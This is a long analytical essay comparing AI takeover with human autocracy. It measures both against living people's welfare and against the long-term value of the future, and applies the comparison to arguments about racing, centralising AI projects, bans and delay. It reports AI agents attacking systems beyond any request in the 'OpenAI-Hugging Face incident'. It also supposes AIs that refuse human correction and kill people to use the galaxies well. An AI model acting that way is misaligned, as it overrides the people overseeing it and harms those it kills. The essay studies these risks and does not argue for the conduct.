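Bostrom is right that a rule about life expectancy is not a complete moral theory, and the same is true of the s × q score. If the reference is an ordinary life of 40 more years, survivors who live 1,400 more years have a q of 35. Killing 97% of humanity then scores 0.03 × 35, or 1.05, slightly more than the score of 1 for leaving everyone alone. If we apply Bostrom's formula for diminishing benefits, q falls to about 14 and the loss is 58%, which still seems far too low. Reporting the death toll separately is therefore safer, because huge benefits for a few survivors can't hide it.

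### Wishes for children and for humanity

Many people now alive care about what happens after their deaths. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that Bostrom's calculation leaves out wishes such as for one's children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. A person-affecting view can count these wishes because existing people hold them. Bostrom leaves most of them out because he measures the length and quality of people's own lives.

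The paper does discuss concern for relatives. Grandparents who love their grandchildren might prefer a later launch than would suit them personally. But young people also love their parents and grandparents, who have less time to wait, and Bostrom thinks the two effects roughly cancel out. He told Kulveit that the wish for humanity to survive belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside and might never write. He also said he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct, but thought it might be part of a more complex view.

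This reply is less convincing for the wish that humanity survive than for love of relatives. Affection between old and young may balance out, but no obvious group wants humanity to end, which would offset those who want it to survive. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives an economic version of the same point. For purely selfish people, the risk of dying alone and the risk of dying with everyone else have the same effect on how much they care about the future. For people who care about their descendants, extinction is worse, because having children can't protect against it.

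The effect of such wishes on Bostrom's results depends on their strength. One reader rebuilt his model with people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, purely selfish people would launch after eight months and expect to live another 1,120 years. The more generous people would wait 11 years and expect another 1,008. The risk when they launched would be about 6%, compared with 19% at the selfish date. In every case the reader tried, the more generous people waited at least four years. The reader also found a mistake in one of Bostrom's tables, which lists a wait of about 31 years as 14.

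Nobody knows whether most people would make that sacrifice. One defender of the paper cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. A critic was confident that almost any politician would be horrified by a future in which everyone became infertile but lived happily until death. The s × q score would show no loss in that case unless we count wishes about the future of humanity.

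In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom argues that Bostrom's calculation is far from what ordinary people want. He imagines asking the average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He expects most people to be bewildered by the question, rather than to answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He considers it unacceptably paternalistic to impose such a risk on the grounds that people are confused about what is good for them, and thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should consent first.

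If we count what living people want for humanity, AI takeover is worse for them than if we count only deaths. A takeover that caused extinction would kill everyone and also end any family or culture they hoped would continue. An autocracy would usually leave people with descendants, though perhaps not free ones. People who cared only that humanity survived might tolerate that, but not those who wanted their grandchildren to govern themselves.

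## Why do the two measures give such different ratios?

An AI takeover could be 20 times as bad as human autocracy for people now alive but only 1.3 times as bad for the long-term future. The table shows how this can happen, and how the outcome that is worse on one measure can be better on the other. As before, v is an outcome's share of the long-term value that a free humanity would achieve, s is the share of living people who survive, and q is the survivors' welfare compared with life in a free society that has advanced AI.

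All the inputs are illustrative. In case A, the value share for AI takeover is in the middle of Greenblatt's 10–30% range and the survival rate matches his guess, but no published estimates support the other inputs.

| | A: both outcomes are mixed | B: deadly AIs, comfortable autocracy | C: well-disposed but violent AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| v under AI takeover | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| v under autocracy | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
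| Cosmic loss from AI takeover (1 − v) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Cosmic loss from autocracy (1 − v) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cosmic loss ratio | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.67 |
| s and q under AI takeover | 0.5 and 0.5 | Nobody survives | 0.75 and 0.9 |
| s and q under autocracy | 0.95 and 0.8 | 1 and 0.95 | 0.95 and 0.8 |
| Living people's loss from AI takeover (1 − s × q) | 0.75 | 1 | 0.325 |
| Living people's loss from autocracy (1 − s × q) | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
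| Loss ratio for living people | 3.1 | 20 | 1.35 |

Cases A and B differ only in what happens to people on Earth, so the ratio for living people rises from 3.1 to 20 while the cosmic ratio stays the same. In case C, the AIs use the galaxies better than the autocrat would but kill a quarter of humanity, so AI takeover is the smaller loss for the long-term future but the larger loss for people now alive.

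### The ceiling on the ratio

At most 100% of the value can be lost to AI takeover unless the outcome is worse than nothing, so the loss ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the fraction lost under autocracy. If an autocrat would waste 60% of the future's value, AI takeover can be at most 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as bad, even if the AIs create nothing of value. If the autocrat would reduce living people's welfare by only 5%, the limit is 1/0.05, or 20, which Case B reaches because the AIs kill everyone.

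A rich autocrat could easily reduce the loss to living people, since eight billion people need so few resources. But making them comfortable would barely reduce the cosmic loss, which depends on what happens in billions of galaxies. To reduce that loss by much, the autocrat would have to use the galaxies well or let other people use them.

The ceiling no longer applies if an AI takeover could be worse than an empty universe. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says that AIs with strange preferences about humans might create a universe that is somewhat bad overall, though probably much less bad than one designed to maximise suffering. If such a universe had a v of −0.5, the loss would be 150%, or 2.5 times the loss from an autocrat who wasted 60%. A cruel autocrat would lower the ratio. If the autocrat's v were −0.5 and the AIs left the universe empty, the ratio would be 1/1.5, or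 0.67.

The ceiling is also a reason to be careful about averaging ratios when an autocracy might turn out well or badly. Suppose living people are equally likely to lose 5% or 95% of their welfare under an autocracy, and would lose 75% under an AI takeover. The ratio is 15 if the autocrat is kind and 0.8 if the autocrat is brutal, which averages about 8. But the average loss from autocracy is 50%, so AI takeover is only 1.5 times as bad in expectation. Averaging the ratios exaggerates the difference because the small loss under a kind autocrat produces a very large ratio.

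### Value kept and value lost

Calling one outcome "ten times worse" than another might mean that it keeps a tenth as much of the possible value or that it loses ten times as much. If AIs would keep 1% of the possible value and an autocrat 10%, the autocrat keeps ten times as much, but the AIs lose only 1.1 times as much (99% compared with 90%). If AIs would keep 90% and an autocrat 99%, the autocrat keeps only 1.1 times as much, but the AIs lose ten times as much.

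Measuring losses against a better reference future brings their ratio even closer to 1. Suppose a free humanity would achieve only a tenth of the value of the best feasible future, which is more than MacAskill expects. Measured against that best future, the value shares in case A shrink from 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.02 and 0.04. The losses become 98% and 96%, and their ratio falls from 1.3 to 1.02. The autocrat would still create twice as much value as the AIs, but the ratio of losses makes the two takeovers look almost equally bad.

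The difference between the losses is often more useful than their ratio. In both examples with a factor of ten, replacing the AIs with the autocrat would save 9% of the possible value. In case A, it would save 20% of the future's value and 51% of living people's welfare. In case C, it would save 8.5% of living people's welfare but lose 20% of the future's value. Combining those two percentages requires deciding how much the long-term future matters compared with people now alive.

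### Why deaths hardly affect the cosmic measure

If the AIs in case A killed nobody but treated everyone as badly as they treat the survivors, living people would lose 50% of their welfare instead of 75%. The ratio for living people would fall from 3.1 to 2.1. The cosmic ratio would barely change, because keeping everyone alive would use only a tiny share of the universe's resources.

One reader of the Redwood Research notes roughly estimated, in absolute terms, how much computation would be forgone to keep a person alive. The reader assumed that a kilogram of matter could perform 10^35 computer operations per second and that a person needs 100 times their own weight in matter to live in minimal comfort. Keeping someone alive for one second would then mean forgoing about 10^39 operations, roughly what all of today's computers could perform in three billion years. The reader concluded that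 AIs would not keep people in biological form after a takeover. Another commenter replied that anyone who accepted this argument could apply it to their own values, and might conclude that, on reflection, they would most prefer a universe without biological humans. The commenter called this idea "kind of heretical" but was not convinced that it was wrong.

### How well-disposed AIs could still kill people

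AIs could want a good future and still kill two billion people to get it, as in case C. As Davidson pointed out in his essay for Forethought, an AI can refuse human correction without having bad long-term aims. It might want much of what we want but not respect the usual limits on how to get it.

An AI that cared only about the total amount of well-being might even think it right to kill people. If the reachable universe contains 10^21 stars, a month's delay to keep humanity alive would lose about 17 billion of them, or two for every person on Earth. Bostrom's cautious estimate in *Astronomical Waste* is that each star might support ten billion people. The AI's decision would therefore be right by the cosmic measure alone.

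Greenblatt asked how humans would treat aliens who wanted to keep living on their planet rather than let humans turn it into computers. He thought it reasonably plausible that humans, or AIs, would respect the aliens' wishes. A reader replied that humans might scan the aliens' brains and run them on computers anyway, because the same planet could then support vastly more aliens or humans. Greenblatt counts scanning people and running them on computers against their will as killing them, so even a civilisation that cared a great deal about aliens might kill them by his definition.

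With the welfare figures in case C, AI takeover becomes the greater loss for living people once it kills more than about 16% of them, well below the 50% that Greenblatt expects. The assumption that the AIs would use the galaxies better than the autocrat is more doubtful. Davidson leaned towards preferring AI takeover, but an illustrative graph in his essay for Forethought shows the cosmic endowment being used less well after an AI takeover than after a human one.

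### The choice of reference point

The reference life can change the ratio for living people even more than the number of deaths can. The next table uses Bostrom's figures of 40 more years of life without advanced AI and 1,400 with it, along with case B's assumptions that an AI takeover would kill everyone and that an autocrat would keep everyone alive at 95% of the reference quality of life. It compares an autocrat who shares the medicine with one who withholds it.

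| | Compared with 40 more years of ordinary life | Compared with 1,400 more years in a free society |
|---|---|---|
| Autocrat shares the medicine | q is about 33, a large gain, so the ratio has no useful meaning | q is 0.95, a loss of 5%, and the ratio is 20 |
| Autocrat withholds the medicine | q is 0.95, a loss of 5%, and the ratio is 20 | q is 0.03, a loss of 97%, and the ratio is 1.03 |

When the autocrat shares the medicine and the reference is an ordinary life, living people gain from the autocracy, so its loss is negative. Dividing the loss from AI takeover by this negative loss gives −0.03, which doesn't measure how bad either outcome is. The ratio is also unreliable when the autocracy's loss is barely above zero. It is 100 if living people lose 1% of their welfare and 1,000 if they lose 0.1%, although hardly anyone would notice the difference between those two lives.

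If both outcomes are gains, the ratio can make the worse outcome look better. Suppose the AIs kill half of humanity and give the survivors 1,400 years of life at the ordinary quality. Average lifetime welfare is then 17.5 times that of an ordinary life, a gain of 16.5. The autocrat who shares the medicine provides a gain of about 32. Dividing the gain from AI takeover by the gain from autocracy gives about 0.5, which means that takeover brings half the benefit. A reader who took 0.5 for a ratio of losses would conclude that takeover is half as bad as autocracy.

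When the autocrat withholds the medicine and the reference is a long life in a free society, the ratio is close to 1 because missing that life is almost as great a loss as dying. Bostrom found a similar effect in his work on when to launch superintelligence. Once life after a successful launch is good enough, making it 1,000 or 10,000 times better than life today hardly changes the best launch date, because nearly all that matters by then is whether people live to enjoy it.

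The cosmic measure can have the same problem. An autocrat who filled a single galaxy with happy people would be an enormous gain compared with a humanity that never left Earth. We can avoid this by using a free humanity that settles space as the reference, unless the autocrat or the AIs would do better than free people.

### Does it matter whether 25% or 90% of people die?

Greenblatt wrote in his Redwood Research notes that, on typical worldviews, whether you expect an AI takeover to kill 25% of people or 90% "probably shouldn't alter your actions much". He said the same about whether the chance of human extinction is 10% or 90%. He is right on the cosmic measure, because the deaths hardly affect v.

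He is also right for many people who care mainly about those now alive. An AI takeover would kill two billion people if the figure is 25% and more than seven billion if it is 90%, and either toll is an overwhelming reason to prevent a takeover. One Redwood Research reader thought AIs much less likely to spare us than Greenblatt did, but still agreed that the issue makes little difference to most decisions. The exception was decisions that depend on whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right that everyone would die.

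But the death toll can determine which danger to work on. If the survivors of an AI takeover would have a q of 0.9, living people would lose 32.5% of their welfare if a quarter of them died and 91% if nine-tenths did. Suppose that they would lose 24% under autocracy, as in case C, but that autocracy is twice as likely as AI takeover and no harder to prevent. In expectation, its 24% loss then counts as much as a 48% loss from AI takeover. Someone who wanted to help living people should therefore work on autocracy if an AI takeover would kill 25% of them and on AI takeover if it would kill 90%.

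The death toll can also affect when to launch superintelligence, if we read the risk in Bostrom's basic model as the expected share of humanity that dies. With a 30% chance of an AI takeover, that share is 7.5% if a takeover kills 25% of people and 27% if it kills 90%. When safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the best time to launch in his model is once the risk is no higher than about 19%. That means launching immediately if a takeover would kill 25% of people, but waiting about three and a half years if it would kill 90%.

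That calculation assumes that survivors of an AI takeover would get the same medicine that people would get after a successful launch. If they got only another 40 years, they would lose nearly all of the 1,400 years they could have had. The expected loss from launching would then be between 29% and 30% whichever death toll we used, so the best launch date would be almost the same. Greenblatt's claim therefore holds even for living people if survivors would miss most of what advanced AI could offer them.

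### Is the real disagreement about diminishing returns?

In his 2023 exchange with Barnett, Greenblatt suggested that the disagreement is more about diminishing returns than about whose lives count. Someone might care only about people who exist now, but value every extra year of good life for them as much as the last. Greenblatt thought such a person should want to use much of the universe to run happy copies of existing people. He argued that nobody proposes this in practice because those who say they hold person-affecting views really care about existing people's preferences in a way that has diminishing returns.

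In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen examine whether one person's well-being could depend mostly on the far future. They conclude that ending ageing would not be enough to make the far future overwhelmingly important for that person. At the death rate of 30-year-old Americans, 0.13% a year, someone who never aged would live for another 770 years on average. Their expected years of life after the next century would be less than eight times those during it, whereas Gustafsson and Kosonen require a ratio of 10,000.

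A single computer simulation of the person that ran forever would probably not be enough either. Gustafsson and Kosonen think that what matters in survival may be psychological continuity, such as the memories linking a person now to a person later. If each year's version keeps only 99% of the previous year's psychology and the links weaken accordingly, an endless simulation is worth 99 years of life to the original person. To meet their threshold, it would have to keep 99.9999% each year.

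Making many copies could be enough, depending on how we count them. Suppose a computer could run one copy of you for four happy years or two copies for three happy years each. If we add the copies' lives together, two copies are better for you because they live six years in total. If we average them, as though you had an equal chance of becoming either copy, two copies are worth only three years, so one copy is better.

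Gustafsson and Kosonen defend adding. They start with the single copy that lives for four years. Running a second copy for one happy year should not make things worse for you. Next, they take a year from the longer life and add two to the shorter one, so that each copy lives for three years. This makes things better. Anyone who accepts both steps should prefer the two copies to the single one.

Greenblatt's claim about copies holds only if simulations are conscious, people can survive as simulations in the way that matters, and extra copies add to a person's welfare. Gustafsson and Kosonen find their assumptions about survival and added welfare plausible but not certain, and don't claim that uploading is likely to work. They argue that even a small chance could make the far future dominate some living people's expected well-being, because the number of copies could be so large.

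#### Would anyone want a universe full of copies?

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a model in which many people might fund a shared good that a single dictator would not. Each person wants basic goods such as food and shelter, simulations of themselves, and the shared good, which everyone values a little and could be new civilisations of happy people. Only basic goods bring steeply diminishing returns, so people who are already rich spend all their extra money on the other two. In one example, a million people each own a galaxy and value simulations of themselves 1,000 times as much as the shared good. If they all agree to fund the shared good, each gets a million times as much of it as they could fund alone, and is 1,000 times better off by their own standards. A dictator has nobody to make this agreement with and so funds the simulations.

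Today's behaviour may not tell us much about what people who owned galaxies would want. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* says that rich people might go on wanting more for themselves, "collecting galaxies like stamps", and observes that billionaires give only a slightly larger share of their wealth to charity than other people do. But it also says that present behaviour fits a model in which people spend a fixed share of their money on each kind of good, and that it is "massively uncertain" what people will want in the long run.

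The next table applies three views to some extreme futures. It assumes that every happy life is equally good.

| Future | Everyone counts, no diminishing returns | Only people now alive count, no diminishing returns, copies add | Only people now alive count, strongly diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs kill everyone and fill the galaxies with happy strangers | Almost no loss | Almost total loss | Total loss |
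| An autocrat keeps everyone comfortable and fills the galaxies with happy copies of the autocrat | Almost no loss | Almost no loss | Little loss |
| An autocrat keeps everyone comfortable and leaves the galaxies empty | Almost total loss | Almost total loss | Little loss |

Greenblatt is right that diminishing returns can matter more than the choice between person-affecting and impersonal views. If the autocrat leaves the galaxies empty and returns don't diminish, the loss is almost total on both views, even though one counts only people now alive. But the choice of view still matters if AIs fill the galaxies with happy new beings, because a total utilitarian would see almost no loss, while someone who counted only people now alive would see an almost total one.

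The autocrat's copies also show a problem with simply adding up well-being. Almost all the benefit goes to one person, yet the total is the same as if the copies were of everybody. If only the total matters, AI takeover could be vastly worse than autocracy, because it wouldn't count as a loss for one person to get the shares of the universe that billions of people would have had. Most people who care about those now alive would surely also care how the benefits are shared.

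#### How fast must the benefits diminish?

Even with diminishing returns, distant galaxies may still matter to people now alive. *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes a model by the economist Charles Jones in which each doubling of consumption is worth the same. People with these preferences would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone in return for a 50-fold rise in consumption. If the risk from AI doubled, they would choose never to run AI.

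A 50-fold rise is between five and six doublings. Going from a trillionth of the universe's resources to all of them would be about 40 doublings, seven times as many. People who valued every doubling equally would therefore still have a considerable stake in the rest of the universe, if they could find a way to benefit from it.

That stake would be small only if the benefits of wealth levelled off, so that even infinite wealth could improve life by only a limited amount. Jones found that people with preferences like these would accept far less risk from AI in return for economic growth. They might accept more if AI also lengthened their lives, because extra years of life directly offset the risk of losing years. So distant galaxies matter little to the comparison for living people if more wealth stops making much difference to their lives, or if nobody now alive could use those galaxies.

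### When the two measures agree

An outcome is worse by both measures whenever it is worse both for people on Earth and for the rest of the universe, as AI takeover is in cases A and B. This could happen often if the same motives determine what happens in both places. AIs that were completely indifferent to well-being might kill everyone and also waste the galaxies, while a sadistic autocrat might spread suffering both on Earth and beyond it. Both ratios would be close to 1 if the autocrat, like the AIs, killed nearly everyone and created almost nothing of value.

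Greenblatt thought the two measures would also usually give similar advice about how long to delay advanced AI. He guessed that people who care mainly about the long-term future should stop waiting when another year would cut the chance of catastrophe by only 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points. For people who care only about those now alive, with strongly diminishing returns, he put the figure at about 1 percentage point. Bostrom's basic model implies stopping at about 2 percentage points if the risk falls by a tenth each year.

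Waiting is therefore better on both measures while each year of delay reduces the risk by several percentage points. How much longer it is worth waiting on one measure than on the other depends on how quickly safety work progresses. If the risk halves every year, the yearly reduction takes about three years to fall from 1 percentage point to 0.1. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the same fall takes about 22 years, and many people now alive would die while those who care mainly about the long-term future were still waiting.

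## Which measure do policy arguments use?

People who argue about AI policy rarely say whether they judge outcomes by what happens to people now alive or by how much of the long-term future's value would be lost. A reader can usually tell from what the author treats as the worst feature of the outcome, and from whether the author would still object if everyone survived in comfort. It then helps to check whether the conclusion holds under the other measure.

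Suppose someone opposes building superintelligence because it would kill their children. They are using the living-people comparison if they would drop the objection once they learned that the AIs would keep every family safe and rich. If they would still object because the AIs would waste the galaxies, they are using the cosmic-value comparison. They might also object because even a comfortable family would have no say in collective decisions, but that concern is about living people too. We can tell which comparison an author is using by asking whether they care what happens after everyone now alive has died.

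The choice of measure matters most when a policy reduces one danger and increases the other. If a policy cuts the chance of AI takeover by *a* percentage points and raises the chance of human autocracy by *b*, it reduces the expected loss when *b*/*a* is smaller than the loss ratio (the loss from takeover divided by the loss from autocracy).

In case A of the previous section, AI takeover would lose 80% of the future's value and autocracy 60%, a ratio of 1.3. Living people would lose 75% of their welfare under AI takeover and 24% under autocracy, a ratio of 3.1. A policy that adds two points of autocracy risk for each point of takeover risk it removes would therefore be good for living people but bad for the long-term future. Most of these inputs are invented, but they are useful for testing arguments, as in the examples below.

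### Racing a rival autocracy

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares the AI systems he expects within a few years to 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appearing in a data centre. He says a national security adviser should fear that they might take over the world for reasons of their own, or that an existing government might use them to do it. He thinks building AI slowly enough to prevent the first outcome is "in genuine tension" with keeping democracies ahead of autocracies, which he considers necessary to prevent the second.

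If a rival takes the lead, he most fears a "global totalitarian dictatorship". He describes armed drones that follow every citizen, AI systems that read all the world's messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, and propaganda tailored to each person over years. These are harms to the people who live under the regime. He thinks they could happen without anyone conquering the world, because several great powers might each repress their own population. He thinks the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI.

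Amodei wants more for people than comfort. Elsewhere in the essay he worries about AI systems that tell people what to do at every moment, which might give them a "good" life without freedom or any pride in what they achieve. He also writes of attempts to steal people's freedom permanently, and suggests that democracy may be the only viable form of government if humanity is to have a good future. So he shows some concern for the long term, but he doesn't discuss what a dictator would do with other galaxies. He is mainly concerned with people, and treats their loss of freedom as a harm in itself.

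Suppose that racing a rival autocracy raises the chance of AI takeover by 5 percentage points and cuts the chance of autocracy by 10. Racing then saves 6% of the long-term future's value on average and loses 4%, so it is worthwhile by that measure. But it saves only 2.4% of the welfare of people now alive and loses 3.75%, so it isn't worthwhile for them. Amodei makes the argument for racing mostly in terms of living people, but under these assumptions it works better in terms of the long-term future.

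This happens because case A's autocrat leaves most people alive and fairly well off, whereas Amodei has a much crueller regime in mind. If survivors' welfare under the autocrat were 20% of what it would be in a free society, rather than 80%, living people would lose 81% under autocracy and racing would save 8.1%. The case for racing would then hold on both measures. So anyone who argues for racing on behalf of people now alive has to show that the rival would treat them very badly, not just that it would rule them.

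People who argue for racing also have to show that it would prevent autocracy, rather than change who the autocrat is. If winning the race cut the chance of autocracy imposed from abroad by 10 percentage points but raised the chance of autocracy at home by 4, only the net reduction of 6 points would count in favour of racing. Amodei recognises this problem. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the actors that worry him, after the Chinese Communist Party, and also lists AI companies. He compares a democracy's AI arsenal to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that one person or a handful could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

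Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". It isn't clear which capabilities such a lead would involve, how long it would last, or how a small advantage in the best AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to make those other factors irrelevant.

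These objections concern probability. Someone could agree with Amodei about how terrible the dictatorship would be and still think that racing does little to prevent it. If racing cut the chance of autocracy by only 4 percentage points while raising the chance of AI takeover by 5, it would fail on the cosmic measure and, even with the crueller ruler, on the living-people measure.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions the idea that one side could win the race and be safe. The first AGI might be harmless but a later, more powerful system misaligned, or someone might misuse an aligned AGI long after it was built. With several separate dangers, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is higher than the chance that any particular one does. The argument works on either measure as long as each catastrophe would be very bad, because it doesn't depend on ranking them.

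#### Why Amodei now wants to slow down

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He thought authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped, and that nobody could make them comply with an agreement. The most he thought feasible was to deny them advanced chips for a few years, giving democracies some extra time to build AI more carefully. One critic replied that Amodei rejected "doomerism" about misaligned AI but showed a similar doomerism about slowing down.

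By September he had changed his recommendation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development roughly that summer, and a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

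Both reasons make a loss of control seem more likely, but neither makes an AI takeover worse or a dictatorship better than Amodei had thought. The September essay also says that slowing down has become more useful, because researchers can now study models capable enough to show what goes wrong. Amodei could therefore change his advice without changing his view of which outcome is worse.

Amodei (2026) still opposes a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. The point about benefits depends on the living-people measure. In the September essay, he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. A delay of a few years could therefore be fatal to many people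 now alive, but it would barely reduce the value of the long-term future.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the November essay is too optimistic. Amodei wants Anthropic to set an example that other companies will copy, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's own standard is "still woefully inadequate", so encouraging others to race towards both that standard and superintelligence is a poor bargain. But he and Amodei both think that there are other ways to slow China down and that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. They disagree about how likely careful companies are to lose control of their AI, and switching from one measure of severity to the other would not settle that.

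Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) makes a narrower case for staying ahead. It warns that AI could soon help governments "repress citizens at unprecedented scale" and alter the balance of power among nations. Repression harms living people, but whether a change in the balance of power is a loss on either measure depends on what the stronger side would do with its power.

### One AI project or several

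Some people want to merge the leading Western efforts to build AGI into a single project. This could reduce the risk of AI takeover, because a project with no competitors would have less reason to rush. But it would also give a smaller group of people more power.

Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours discusses this trade-off. Besides removing the pressure to neglect safety, concentrated power could prevent war between great powers if one country held all of it. Fewer people would also have access to AI that could help them build biological weapons. But the struggle to become the sole power might make countries and companies take bigger gambles for fear of losing. Hadshar also argues that regulation and international agreements could reduce the other dangers without a dictatorship, and concludes that it isn't clear whether concentrating power would reduce or increase the other risks from AI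 overall.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* describes the effect of centralising as "very unclear", but tentatively concludes that centralising is probably bad on balance because of the risk of concentrated power.

Hadshar's profile gives two reasons to fear concentrated power. The first is tyranny, which harms living people, as in the Cambodian massacres. The second is that the world could "miss out on really good futures" even under a kind ruler. People would lose their political power, fewer ways of life would survive, and the ruler might never question their own moral views. Hadshar asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. A permanent moral mistake does most of its damage after everyone now alive has died, so this second reason is closer to the cosmic-value comparison. It would still apply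 if the ruler made everyone rich, though the objection based on harm to living people would be weaker.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI improves fast enough, the first project to build AGI could decide what happens to the whole world. It might seize the resources of space and stop anyone else from doing the same, or it could choose to give power back, for example by publishing its AI models or handing them to political leaders. This argument matters mostly to the cosmic measure, because control of distant galaxies would hardly affect most people now alive but could determine nearly all of the future's value.

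Whether to centralise AI development could depend on which measure is used. Suppose that a single project would cut the chance of AI takeover from 20% to 15% but raise the chance of autocracy from 5% to 13%. In case A, centralising would on average save 4% of the future's value but lose 4.8%, so it would be a mistake on the cosmic measure. It would save 3.75% of living people's welfare and lose only 1.9%, so it would be a good idea on the living-people measure. Forethought's best guess, that centralising would be bad, is therefore easier to defend on the cosmic measure, where an autocrat does almost as much damage as misaligned AIs. On the living-people measure, it holds only if the autocrat is cruel or the chance of autocracy rises much more.

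One reader of Forethought's article thought its conclusion depended entirely on a low probability of AI takeover, which the article did not model. Concentrated human power is a danger only if humans stay in control of the AI. If AIs would take over 80% of the time whoever built them, an autocrat could rule in at most the other 20%. Even a small proportional cut in the chance of takeover would then matter more than a large change in who controlled the AI. Another reader pointed out that the benefit of a single project depends on how competently it would be run.

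*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that such a project might make a takeover less likely by working hard to find out how difficult alignment is, setting measures of progress in advance, and stopping if it was not on course to succeed. The paper's reason is that losing control of AIs more powerful than us would be "irreversible and likely catastrophic". Irreversibility adds less to the loss on the living-people measure than on the cosmic one, because even a takeover that lasted only a century would cover the rest of most living people's lives, unless medicine greatly extended them.

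Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use another standard. They think AI takeover is especially likely to count as an ethical catastrophe if it takes away humanity's control over its future and disenfranchises everyone. If that is the worst feature of a takeover, how comfortably people live afterwards makes no difference to the comparison. The loss ratio is also close to 1, because human autocracy disenfranchises everyone except the autocrat and a few allies. On this standard, centralising is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of takeover by more than it raises the risk of autocracy. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also think it plausible that no human can be trusted with so much power.

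Some policies avoid the trade-off. Hadshar's examples include auditing AI systems for hidden aims, which makes it harder for both people and AIs to tamper with them, and sharing the best AI more widely where this is safe. Forethought likewise recommends work that would help whether there is one project or several. If a policy reduces both dangers, people who use different measures can support it without agreeing on which outcome is worse.

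### Warnings that everyone will die

Yudkowsky and Soares name the worst feature of AI takeover in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This is the simplest form of the living-people comparison. Nobody survives, so there is no need to ask how well survivors live or what political power they have. Readers need only care about their own lives or those of people they know, and don't need an opinion about the long-term future.

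Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would be false if the AIs kept everyone alive and comfortable, but their policy conclusion could still hold when judged by the value of the long-term future. They expect the AIs to pursue aims that humans would find worthless. If they are right, the AIs would waste nearly all of that value even if they spared the eight billion people on Earth.

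AIs could kill a great many people and then use the galaxies well, as in case C of the previous section, so the deaths alone do not show that the future would be worthless. Barnett doubted that a total utilitarian has any strong reason to prefer aligned AI. He could accept that everyone would die and still reject the long-term future as a reason for a ban. An argument from "everyone dies" to "the future loses its value" therefore needs an extra premise about what the AIs would do afterwards.

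How long a ban should last also depends on the measure. A century-long ban would reduce the value of the long-term future very little if AI developers used the time well. But nearly everyone now alive would die before it ended, unless medical progress, though slower without superintelligence, saved them. Someone who cares only about living people should support such a long ban only if they think superintelligence would probably kill those people, or if, like Haggstrom's imagined average person, they do not want to gamble for a life of 1,000 years.

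In policy arguments, the claim that literally everyone would die can also help explain why rulers would agree to a ban on superintelligence. If nobody survives, a dictator who builds it dies too, so even a completely selfish ruler has a reason to agree. If a takeover would kill only half of humanity, or has only a one-in-five chance of happening, the same ruler might accept the danger for a chance to rule the world. Greenblatt was probably right that the death toll makes little difference to how hard we should work to prevent a takeover, but it could greatly affect whether rival governments cooperate.

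Amodei and his critics also disagree mostly about the probability of disaster. Amodei accepts that it could be severe, and gives examples of how a powerful AI might come to exterminate humanity, including by deciding that it is playing a video game whose aim is to defeat everyone else. But he rejects the claim that disaster is inevitable. He objects that pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof, and he expects the motives of real AI systems to be more complicated and less single-minded than pessimists assume. Some of his critics think that takeover is much more likely than he implies, and that he unfairly associates this view with people who treat AI risk as a quasi-religious matter.

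### How long to delay

In his 2023 exchange with Barnett about how long to delay AI, Greenblatt suggested that longtermists, who give great weight to the very long-term future, should keep waiting as long as another year would reduce the risk of AI catastrophe by more than that year's other dangers would add. For example, a nuclear war might leave a damaged society that builds AI much less safely, or power might gradually shift between countries. He based his longtermist figure of 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points a year on this reasoning.

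His figure of about 1 point is for someone who counts only people now alive. He assumes that the benefits of extra wealth diminish strongly above the living standard of Americans today, and that the benefits of extra years of life diminish strongly after 500 years.

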